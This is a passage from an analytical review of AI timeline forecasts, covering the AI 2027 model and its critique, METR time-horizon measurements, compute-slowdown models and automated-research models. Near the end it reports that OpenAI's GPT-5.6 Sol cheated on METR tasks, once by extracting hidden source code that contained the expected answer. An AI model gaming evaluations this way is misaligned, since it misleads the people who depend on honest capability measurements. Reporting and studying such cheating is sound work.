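intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

After averaging with compute, a bug in the code made overall progress at the halfway point twice as fast as normal, instead of about 1.4 times as fast. Fixing the bug delayed Lifland's median forecast from the time-horizon method by nine months.

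The corrected superexponential curve fits past data much better, while the exponential one fits the earliest models worse. The AI Futures Project admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since nobody had checked it before publication. The group also gives limited weight to how well a curve fits past data, because METR's trend has few points and combines three different sets of tasks.

titotal's most important point was probably that METR's data could not show which growth curve was right, so the forecasters had to rely on their own judgement. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to the data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they matched it about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other was still at a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a story about why it might be right. The earliest passed both forecasters' thresholds in mid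 2026, METR's long-run trend passed them in 2031 and 2035, and one curve levelled off and never reached either. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited the project's own blog.

#### The graph

The AI 2027 website showed a rising curve next to METR's measurements, under a heading about why the forecasters expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. titotal found that the curve did not come from the simulation. In the curve's caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, not 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and including them would have made the fit look worse. When OpenAI released new models that landed near the curve, Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, two of the scenario's authors, presented this as support for their prediction.

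Lifland explained that he had drawn a simplified curve to show the scenario's path and had run out of time to replace it with a real simulation run. He later discovered that the curve also did not match its description, because it applied the 15% to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon instead of each doubling of the horizon.

The AI Futures Project apologised but argued that the mistake had understated its case. The drawn curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, so the new models would have been above the correct curve instead of on it. That may be true, but, as the AI Futures Project also concedes, it supports fast doubling in general more than a superexponential curve. A few months of data are hardly enough to distinguish the two.

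#### The RE-Bench step

titotal's complaint about the gaps method was that the fitted RE-Bench curve never entered the simulation, which used the forecasters' own date ranges. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted result by judgement, and the published description did give those ranges, as titotal later acknowledged. But he agreed that the description was unclear.

He also accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the method. It was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon study. The method extrapolated from the point when RE-Bench saturated, using guesses for the time horizon and doubling time at that point. As titotal pointed out, it could have started from METR's current figures instead. The guesses also shortened the doubling time by about a third, even in the runs that were supposed to hold it constant.

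A larger problem is that the gaps method depends heavily on AI speeding up research. titotal found that without this speed-up, Lifland's median would be about four years later. In the method Lifland trusted most, the disputed growth curve therefore mattered less than the size of the speed-up, which nobody had measured well in 2025.

### What changed

Lifland had begun revising the forecast before titotal's critique appeared, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The largest change in his May 2025 update was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which moved the time-horizon median 13 months later. He also gave r a range of values and changed when superexponential growth could start. Only a quarter of runs began with superexponential growth, and the chance of it starting rose as horizons got longer. titotal found this delayed start odd, but it fits Lifland's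 argument about skills better than the original did.

| Lifland's median for the superhuman coder | Time-horizon method | Gaps method |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| May 2025 update | February 2029 | March 2030 |
| With the later bug fix | November 2029 | Not given |

In the time-horizon method, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It described revisions of this size as normal in a young field and stressed that 30% was still substantial.

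Those revisions moved the median by 27 months, almost entirely through corrections and improvements to the calculation rather than new evidence about AI. An 80% interval from such a simulation covers uncertainty about the inputs, but not the chance that the calculation is wrong or leaves something out. This is a good reason to prefer the forecasters' wider overall views to the results of either method.

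### A flawed model or none

titotal's conclusion was that people should not base major decisions on the forecast, since it had neither a strong theory behind it nor a good record of matching data. titotal declined to offer an alternative model, which would probably be just as shaky, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project answered that everyone has to make some assumption about when advanced AI will arrive. Lifland gave the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. Someone who ignores AI in that decision is in effect betting that it will not change the legal profession soon. He argued that the only alternative to a model is intuition, and that intuition combined with a model should do better than intuition alone. The AI Futures Project compared its work to military war games, which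 can help an army prepare even though they can't predict how a war would go.

The two sides disagree less about practical decisions than their dispute suggests. Both titotal and the AI Futures Project favour plans that work under extreme uncertainty, and the Project adds that such plans must include the possibility that AI advances very quickly. The critique does not rule out a superhuman coder in 2027, and several of titotal's six curves reach at least one of the thresholds by then.

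They disagree more about presentation. titotal thought that the graphs, code and long appendices made guesses look like measurements. Some readers on LessWrong agreed, and suspected that the forecasters had adjusted the inputs until the results matched what they already believed. Others saw the calculation as a rough check that the scenario was not absurd, and thought nobody should have taken it for more. Lifland admitted that he had probably fitted some inputs to his beliefs unintentionally, and that the many adjustable inputs were a reason to distrust the result. In December 2025, the forecasters added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

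In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi wrote that the exchange had gone as it should. He said the forecasters had published a detailed answer, a critic had challenged it in depth, and the next version would be less wrong. He also noted that Kokotajlo had already moved his median to 2028.

Publishing the model was worthwhile because it let people find the bug and work out how much depended on r, which they could not have done if the forecasters had only announced their intuitions. The April 2025 version was much more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than as evidence for a particular year.

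In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that also changed the research speed-up more than the growth curve. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, in significant part because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

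## Compute slowdown, research feedback and later dates, August 2025–February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR measured its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model, xAI's Grok 4. At 80% success, the best horizon rose from 20 to 25 minutes. These results were close to the exponential trend but far below the curve on the AI 2027 website, which reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025.

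The LessWrong user tdko called this strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential curve. Catching up to the curve would have required a model with almost ten times GPT-5's horizon within five months. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was also behind, at about 75%, while AI 2027 had expected 85% by the end of August. One of the AI 2027 forecasters agreed that progress was slower than in the scenario, but said GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the forecasting model's superexponential runs, which differed from the simplified curve on the website.

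He was right about the model. If the 80% horizon started at 15 minutes in March 2025 and the first doubling took 4.5 months, it would be about 33 minutes in August, whether later doublings took the same time or 10% less. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 8 to 65 minutes. GPT-5 was evidence against the drawn curve, but it provided almost no evidence about which growth curve was correct, because the two were still nearly identical in August.

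OpenAI's later coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in November. METR noted that this fell between the predictions from 7-month and 4-month doubling times and was consistent with both. An aggressive extrapolation gave a horizon of at most about 13 hours by April 2026. Agents at that level would still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. One of METR's examples of such a task was setting up software that runs a language model and keeps working through hardware failures, which is a smaller job than keeping a frontier training run going.

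### Why forecasters moved their dates

Many forecasts moved later even though horizons were growing slightly faster than before. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said recent progress may have been faster than the long-term trend, but some forecasters had expected a much bigger jump. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that a large increase in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, could have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was only slightly more than two hours.

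Greenblatt calculated that the horizon doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the long run. The improvement could also have been a single jump when OpenAI released o3. Greenblatt expected doublings of about 170 days for the next two years and built a three-step forecast.

| Step | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| 80% success on month-long tasks | 4 years, so mid 2029 |
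| From there to full automation of research engineering | About 2 years |
| From there to full automation of AI research and development | 3 to 18 months |

Taken together, the steps would be complete between late 2031 and early 2033. Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Full automation before 2029 would probably require agents to finish the first step by early 2028, which would take a doubling every 96 days. Greenblatt gave this a 25% chance. The 2033 estimate fell less because steady progress also made it more reasonable to extend the trend for several more years.

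This forecast is unusually relevant to training runs because full automation of AI research and development would include running them. The two-year second step is Greenblatt's allowance for the difference between test tasks and a company's real engineering. It is a guess, but most forecasts based on time horizons implicitly include the same guess in the horizon they require.

Daniel Kokotajlo largely agreed with Greenblatt but thought superexponential growth more likely. He gave a 35% chance that it would make doublings twice as fast as expected before agents mastered month-long tasks, while Greenblatt gave 10% to 15%. Greenblatt thought people's skills become fully general only at tasks lasting a few months, and that AI's skills would become fully general at longer tasks than that.

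The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts changed. These forecasts are for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all mental work, a harder milestone than automating AI research.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
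| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's August revision followed a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland's July revision came from corrections to the AI 2027 calculation and from METR's trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. Several newspapers made the changes look larger than they were by comparing the new medians with 2027, which was the scenario's most likely year, not its forecasters' median. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, described a similar swing across the field, with forecasts in late 2025 moving even later than they were before reasoning models appeared.

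### A survey about faster research

Greenblatt's third step is short because AI would be speeding up its own development by then. In November 2025, METR thought a tenfold speed-up of AI researchers was unlikely within six months. Such a speed-up would require almost complete automation of engineering, because in some areas reviewing and correcting AI's code probably takes more than 10% of the time a person needs to write it.

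METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from August 2025, considered a smaller speed-up. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. At Aschenbrenner's rate of an order of magnitude a year, that would be a millionfold increase in two years.

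The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and that any speed-up would most likely come from better post-training. METR then asked how the estimates would change if AI outperformed human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. A score above human level on RE-Bench would have changed the estimates little, because many participants already expected one by 2027.

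The experts' median hardly moved, which is odd. If they thought automated research was the main route to a tripled pace, evidence of it should have raised their estimate. They may already have expected AI to pass that test, or the median of eight answers may be unreliable. METR warns that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions and that some seem to have understood the definition differently. The survey is weak evidence about the probability, but it suggests the groups would largely agree once they saw how AI does on long research projects.

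### Time horizons when compute slows

METR's trend will continue only if its causes do, and one of them, growth in compute, will probably slow around the end of the decade. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much such a slowdown would delay long time horizons.

In their model, compute helps in two ways. Larger training runs produce better models, and more computing power for experiments leads to better algorithms. The model starts from two relationships:

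time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

F can be any smooth function. λ describes how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Algorithmic progress takes some months to settle at the rate in the second equation. If training and experimental compute grow equally fast, the two equations combine into

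growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1% and algorithms stay the same. OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons both grew at steady, nearly equal rates from 2018 to 2025. Under this model, that is possible only if γ was constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

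METR argued in its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, that the effect would be milder because companies would partly make up for limited compute by investing more in algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, companies can't compensate this way because algorithmic progress also depends on compute.

To check whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The algorithms were nearly the same within each family, so differences in horizon should reflect compute alone. The horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, across about four orders of magnitude. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened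 slightly for the largest models.

#### How far the one-month horizon slips

To project future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after that. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. As a result, an AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

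The delay is larger for harder milestones because more of their doublings come after the slowdown. If the horizon doubles every 7 months until the end of 2028 and every 14 months after that, a milestone that is two doublings away at the end of 2028 is delayed by 14 months, and one that is six doublings away is delayed by three and a half years. Training runs need very reliable agents, so a compute slowdown would delay autonomous frontier training more than the figures for 50% success suggest. METR's early figures implied a one-month horizon at 80% success in early 2031, and a seven-year delay would move that to about 2038.

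When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute grows, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success rose from two years to seven. This version of the model fitted the Llama and Qwen results slightly better.

#### The missing research labour

The weakest assumption is that only compute, not researchers' work, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by adding OpenAI's staff, which had grown about 1.6-fold a year, to their model. Halving compute growth then slowed horizon growth by about 45%, only slightly less than the 50% they found without staff.

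That test counts only human staff, but its figures can also be used to estimate how much AI labour would be needed to prevent the delay. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep horizons on trend. No company can hire that fast, though it might be able to add AI agents at that rate.

AI labour could also speed up AI progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives the condition for progress to keep accelerating as r > 1, where r measures the returns to software research after allowing for ideas that get harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. The estimates that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI imply an r of about 0.64 if experimental compute stays fixed and AI labour grows in line with algorithmic efficiency. AI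 labour would then speed up research, but progress would not keep accelerating without more compute. The estimates are rough and come from one company in a period when AI did little of the research.

At the long-run rate, GPT-5's horizon would grow to about 40 hours by the start of 2028, just as OpenAI's projected compute growth begins to slow. METR expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. The assumption that AI adds no research labour is therefore least plausible in the years when it most affects the forecast. The slowdown analysis is a good argument against extending METR's line unchanged into the 2030s, but 2033 is probably too late even if OpenAI's projections were right.

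Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI sped up AI research.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a model in which it tried to include both a compute slowdown and faster research. The model has three stages: AI automates coding, then catches up with the best human researchers, and then improves itself without human researchers.

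In a comment on the LessWrong version of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Thomas Kwa summarised the model's equations after meeting its developers. With slightly simplified notation, the main ones are:

effective compute: E = training compute × S

coding labour: L = (average of G^(−2) over all coding tasks)^(−1/2)

experiment throughput: X = (a × K^(−0.155) + (1 − a) × (√L)^(−0.155))^(−1/0.155)

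research effort: R = T × X

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

S is software efficiency, the gain from better algorithms. G is the human and AI labour spent on a task, K is experimental compute, adjusted for diminishing returns, T is research taste, and a is the weight given to compute. A better algorithm raises S and therefore effective compute. This makes AI better at coding and research, which leads to more new algorithms.

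#### Automating coding

The model first estimates how the time horizon grows with effective compute, then extends that curve to the horizon an Automated Coder would need. This gives the effective compute at which AI can do all coding tasks. Below that level, the share of coding that AI can do follows an S-curve, which the developers fitted to their estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding.

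The formula for coding labour gives most weight to the slowest tasks. If AI does half the tasks at no cost, human coders can focus on the other half, and total coding labour becomes 2.8 times as large. At 90% automation, it becomes 32 times as large. But many coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so the model takes the square root, and 32 times the labour gives only 5.6 times the speed.

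A shortage of compute for experiments then limits the gains from faster coding. Even unlimited coding labour gives only a finite speed-up. The developers' 90% interval for the maximum ran from 2 to 201 times, making it one of the largest uncertainties about what happens after coding is automated.

#### How long a horizon is enough

Lifland set the required 80% horizon for an Automated Coder at about 125 years of human work, while Kokotajlo set it at three years. If the horizon kept doubling every 5.5 months, it would take about two and a half years to grow from Kokotajlo's threshold to Lifland's.

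Kwa thought both figures far exceeded what AI would need to automate enough coding that experiments and taste became the bottleneck. He also doubted that a three-year horizon was well defined, because it was unclear whether an AI replacing a person on a three-year project would need as much feedback from a manager as a person gets, or less. Another commenter defended long thresholds as an allowance for knowledge that employees never write down. That concern is reasonable for training runs, where people rely on experience with a particular cluster, but it doesn't clearly justify a threshold of 125 years.

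One of the developers replied that the model uses the horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and that another method could produce that estimate. A badly defined horizon therefore matters less, but the estimate still largely determines the date. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth moved the Automated Coder's date five years later, to 2034. Exponential growth combined with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

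#### Research taste

The model measures taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. The median researcher at an AI company scores 1, and the best in a thousand scores 3.7. AI taste rises steadily with effective compute, at a rate the developers estimated from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. Once AI has better taste than a researcher, its judgement replaces theirs, and the company's taste is averaged across the AIs and the remaining researchers.

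Taste multiplies research effort directly, so it matters even when compute is scarce. If AI's taste doubles fast enough compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find, improvements in taste alone keep accelerating progress. This happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings.

Nobody had measured AI's research taste well enough to check these assumptions. Kwa suspected that the best researchers matter more than an average suggests, because they set the direction for everyone else. He also did not know whether the scale holds far above the human range, where it implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas roughly 50 times as good.

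Kokotajlo expected this second stage to last about a year, from an Automated Coder in 2030 to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2031. Autonomous frontier training would probably arrive during this stage.

#### Three to five years later

The AI Futures Project compared the new model with the time-horizon method from AI 2027, using Lifland's median inputs in both. The old method put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027 with superexponential growth, or September 2028 with exponential growth. The new model put it in December 2031. The group divided the five-year difference roughly as follows.

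| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the shift came from measured 80% horizons being shorter than predicted. Nearly all of the rest came from changes to the model and its other inputs. Some of this was not new, since Lifland's corrections earlier in 2025 had already moved the old method's median by 27 months.

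The two years attributed to the smaller AI speed-up come partly from the bug in the old code and partly from diminishing returns. The AI 2027 model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the help lasted. In the new equation, the growth rate is R ÷ S^β. Doubling R doubles growth at first, but S then rises faster, which makes further improvements harder and slows growth again, so AI help has to keep increasing to keep progress fast.

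This correction is convincing, and so is the decision to include compute for experiments. Both would move the forecast dates later regardless of how capable GPT-5 was. But the equations don't determine the size of the effects, and the developers still had to guess many of the inputs.

Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than the superhuman coder. He moved his overall view to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

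Kokotajlo's version of the model gave 2029, and he added a year. The model's date felt too late to him, but he trusted it more than his intuition. He suspected that horizons had grown faster since 2024 because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. He expected growth to fall back towards its long-run rate once reinforcement learning used most of their training compute, because they could no longer increase it at the same pace. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates, and he expected to revise his forecast within a few months.

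### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa found the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, hard to understand and too sensitive to the time horizon. In February 2026, he published a model with eight, which took him about 15 hours to build and write up. Its main equations, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, are:

rate of change of S = (human labour ÷ (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ × S^(1 − β)

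f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v(ln E − ln H)))

f is the share of AI research and development that AI can do. H is the effective compute at which that share is half, and v sets how quickly it rises. α and ζ describe the returns to labour and compute. Dividing human labour by 1 − f reflects that people can concentrate on the work AI can't do.

Kwa guessed that AI could already do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026. Raising the share from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He assumed that compute growth would slow after 2029, and drew each uncertain input from a range. In the median simulation, AI can do more than 99% of the work in late 2032. (A later passage in the same post says mid 2032.)

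Using the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from about 38% to 99% takes roughly 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute. At his starting rate of 13-fold growth a year, that would take until autumn 2031. The simulated date is a year later, so slower compute growth and ideas becoming harder to find delay progress more than AI's help speeds it up.

That help is modest because Kwa expects extra labour to have small returns. At 99% automation, research labour is 100 times as productive, but under his ranges for α, research is only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. The result depends most on v and β. Setting only β to a high value, 0.9, still gives 2034. Kwa found that dates after 2036 required both slow automation and quickly diminishing returns.

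Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or people deliberately slowed it. That conclusion is too strong, because the ranges are all educated guesses and have fixed ends, so the simulations exclude anything beyond them. Kwa also says that testing the model on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research then.

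### Which assumptions matter

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| How it estimates future automation | Extends the time horizon to a threshold | Starts from the share of work AI does now |
| Superexponential growth in time horizon | Allowed | Not used |
| Share of work AI can automate | All coding, then all research | Close to 100%, never all |
| Research taste | A separate skill that can exceed the best humans | Not modelled separately |
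| Replacing slow tasks with fast ones | Possible to a small degree | Impossible |
| Progress with unlimited labour but fixed compute | Limited | Unlimited |

Kwa says the AI Futures Model's fast forecast puts superintelligence at about mid 2031, more than a year before his own model reaches 99% automation. He considers the assumptions of full coding automation and superhuman research taste most responsible for the early date. In the AI Futures Model, raising everyone's research taste from average to that of the best researcher in a thousand would more than triple research effort, an effect similar to that of automating 99% of the work in Kwa's model.

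Superexponential growth also matters, because it brings the Automated Coder sooner and so starts the second stage earlier. Kwa's treatment of labour and compute moves the dates earlier too, but he found that it made little difference, because the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period.

The two models differ less on the date of near-complete automation than on what happens next. Lifland's overall median for the Automated Coder was mid 2032, within months of Kwa's date for 99% automation. In the AI Futures Model, research can then become fully automated, while in Kwa's model a shrinking share of the work can still be done only by people. At the growth rate of early 2026, going from 99% to 99.9% would take about two and a half years, though AI help with research could shorten this. If a frontier training run needs 99.9% automation, Kwa's model would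 put autonomous frontier training around 2034 or 2035.

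## A faster trend and a test suite short of hard tasks, January–June 2026

By the end of 2025, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In January 2026 it replaced the suite behind its time-horizon trend with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. It then remeasured 14 of its 33 earlier models.

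| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks that METR had timed people on | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2023 became steeper because the new suite lowered the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the long-run trend still uses their old values. The average slope since 2019 is unchanged, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well because those in the middle are now lower and those at the end are higher.

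The measured doubling time depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Between the GPT-4 version of November 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon rose from 8.5 to 138 minutes on the old suite, doubling every 159 days, and from 3.6 to 214 minutes on the new suite, doubling every 109 days. About two thirds of that difference comes from the new suite's lower figure for GPT-4, but GPT-4's horizon is close to the range where Nguyen and Fithian later found that the time a task takes humans hardly predicts its difficulty for AI.

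METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them, but it considers the new suite better overall. The old estimate for the period since 2023 had a 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, so the new figure of 131 days is barely inside that range.

### Measurements at the edge of the suite

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at about 14 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March, METR found that it had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves when fitting its S-curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a model that passes most of the suite, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake overstated the horizons of the strongest models. METR says the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The estimate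 for Opus 4.6 fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the revised interval is 5.3 to 66 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview was even harder to measure. METR tested an early version in March and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

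Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If all five take 20 hours, and Mythos's success rate falls with task length about as steeply as its published horizons imply, it would pass about a third of them with a true horizon of 8.5 hours and about 70% with one of 55 hours. The two ends of the interval therefore differ by about two passes out of five, and replacing a couple of the tasks could easily change the result by that much.

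With so little data on long tasks, better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR's Alexander Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The S-curve makes very confident predictions about easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so there are no results on longer tasks to correct this.

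In June, cheating made horizons even harder to estimate. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
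|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

Forecasters can also predict a model's time horizon from its other scores. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* does this with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a horizon of about 34 hours for Mythos Preview at its announcement and 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.8. These estimates assume that the relationship between index and horizon stays the same beyond the range METR could measure.

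Longer tasks are the better solution, but they are slow and expensive to make. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described the new suite as nearly saturated, within about a month of its release. METR later built a second suite with longer tasks.

### The one-month date again

METR's original example started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024 and reached a working month, 167 hours, around autumn 2029. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead gives

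167 hours ÷ 12 hours ≈ 14, or 3.8 doublings

3.8 doublings × 131 days ≈ 500 days

This puts the one-month horizon in June 2027, more than two years earlier. Most of the change comes from the higher starting point. Even if the horizon doubled only every 196 days from February 2026, it would reach a month in early 2028.

| Starting horizon in February 2026 | Doubling time | Date of one-month horizon |
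|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 196 days | Early 2028 |
| 12 hours | 131 days | Mid 2027 |
| 12 hours | 89 days | January 2027 |
| 5.3 hours, bottom of the interval | 131 days | November 2027 |
| 66 hours, top of the interval | 131 days | Summer 2026 |
| 70 minutes, at 80% success | 131 days | Late summer 2028 |

The uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon spans a factor of 12, but this translates to a range of only about 16 months in the forecast date. If growth continues at about the same rate, the forecast of mid 2027 is therefore more reliable than the measurement it starts from. However, GPT-5.6 Sol shows that it may be hard to tell when a model reaches the milestone. It had already passed the milestone in June 2026 if cheating counts as success, but was still nearly four doublings away if cheating counts as failure.

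The one-month horizon also implies less about training runs than it seemed to in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon, while Opus 4.6's is about ten times. If the wider gap persists, an AI with a 50% horizon of one month (167 hours) would have an 80% horizon of about 16 hours and a 90% horizon of about 4 hours. Based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, the 90% horizon would be 19 hours.

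### Why the trend became faster

Changing the tasks made the recent trend steeper, so METR's choice of tasks could explain some of the apparent speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up in METR's horizons and three other measures: an index built from mathematics benchmarks, an index built from WeirdML (a test in which models write machine-learning code), and the ECI.

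For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the earlier results, used it to predict the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. A curve with many parameters can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so testing the predictions is fairer than comparing how well the curves fit.

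Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted these three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. METR's choice of tasks can't fully explain the acceleration, because the mathematics index uses none of them.

WeirdML showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Those other abilities include deciding what to change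 in the next training run.

Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the study can't show whether growth has settled at a faster constant rate or is still speeding up. It also can't show whether the faster rate will last.

*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the new suite, argues that the faster growth probably won't last. Like Kokotajlo in December 2025, the post attributes it to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that can't continue for long. It predicts that growth will slow during 2026 and return to doubling every seven months in 2027. Models would keep their gains, though. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven makes horizons about ten times as long, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the slower rate.

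This disagreement makes little difference to the one-month date. If the doubling time returned to 196 days at the start of 2027, agents would reach the one-month horizon in September 2027 instead of June. The disagreement matters much more for distant thresholds, such as an 80% horizon of one working year. That threshold was almost 11 doublings away in February 2026, and the same slowdown would delay it by about a year and a half.

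By autumn there was still no clear sign of a slowdown. In October, *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) used METR's data to estimate a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. But this is weak evidence that the faster rate will last, because the suite can't reliably measure the models that would show a slowdown.

#### The gap between 50% and 80%

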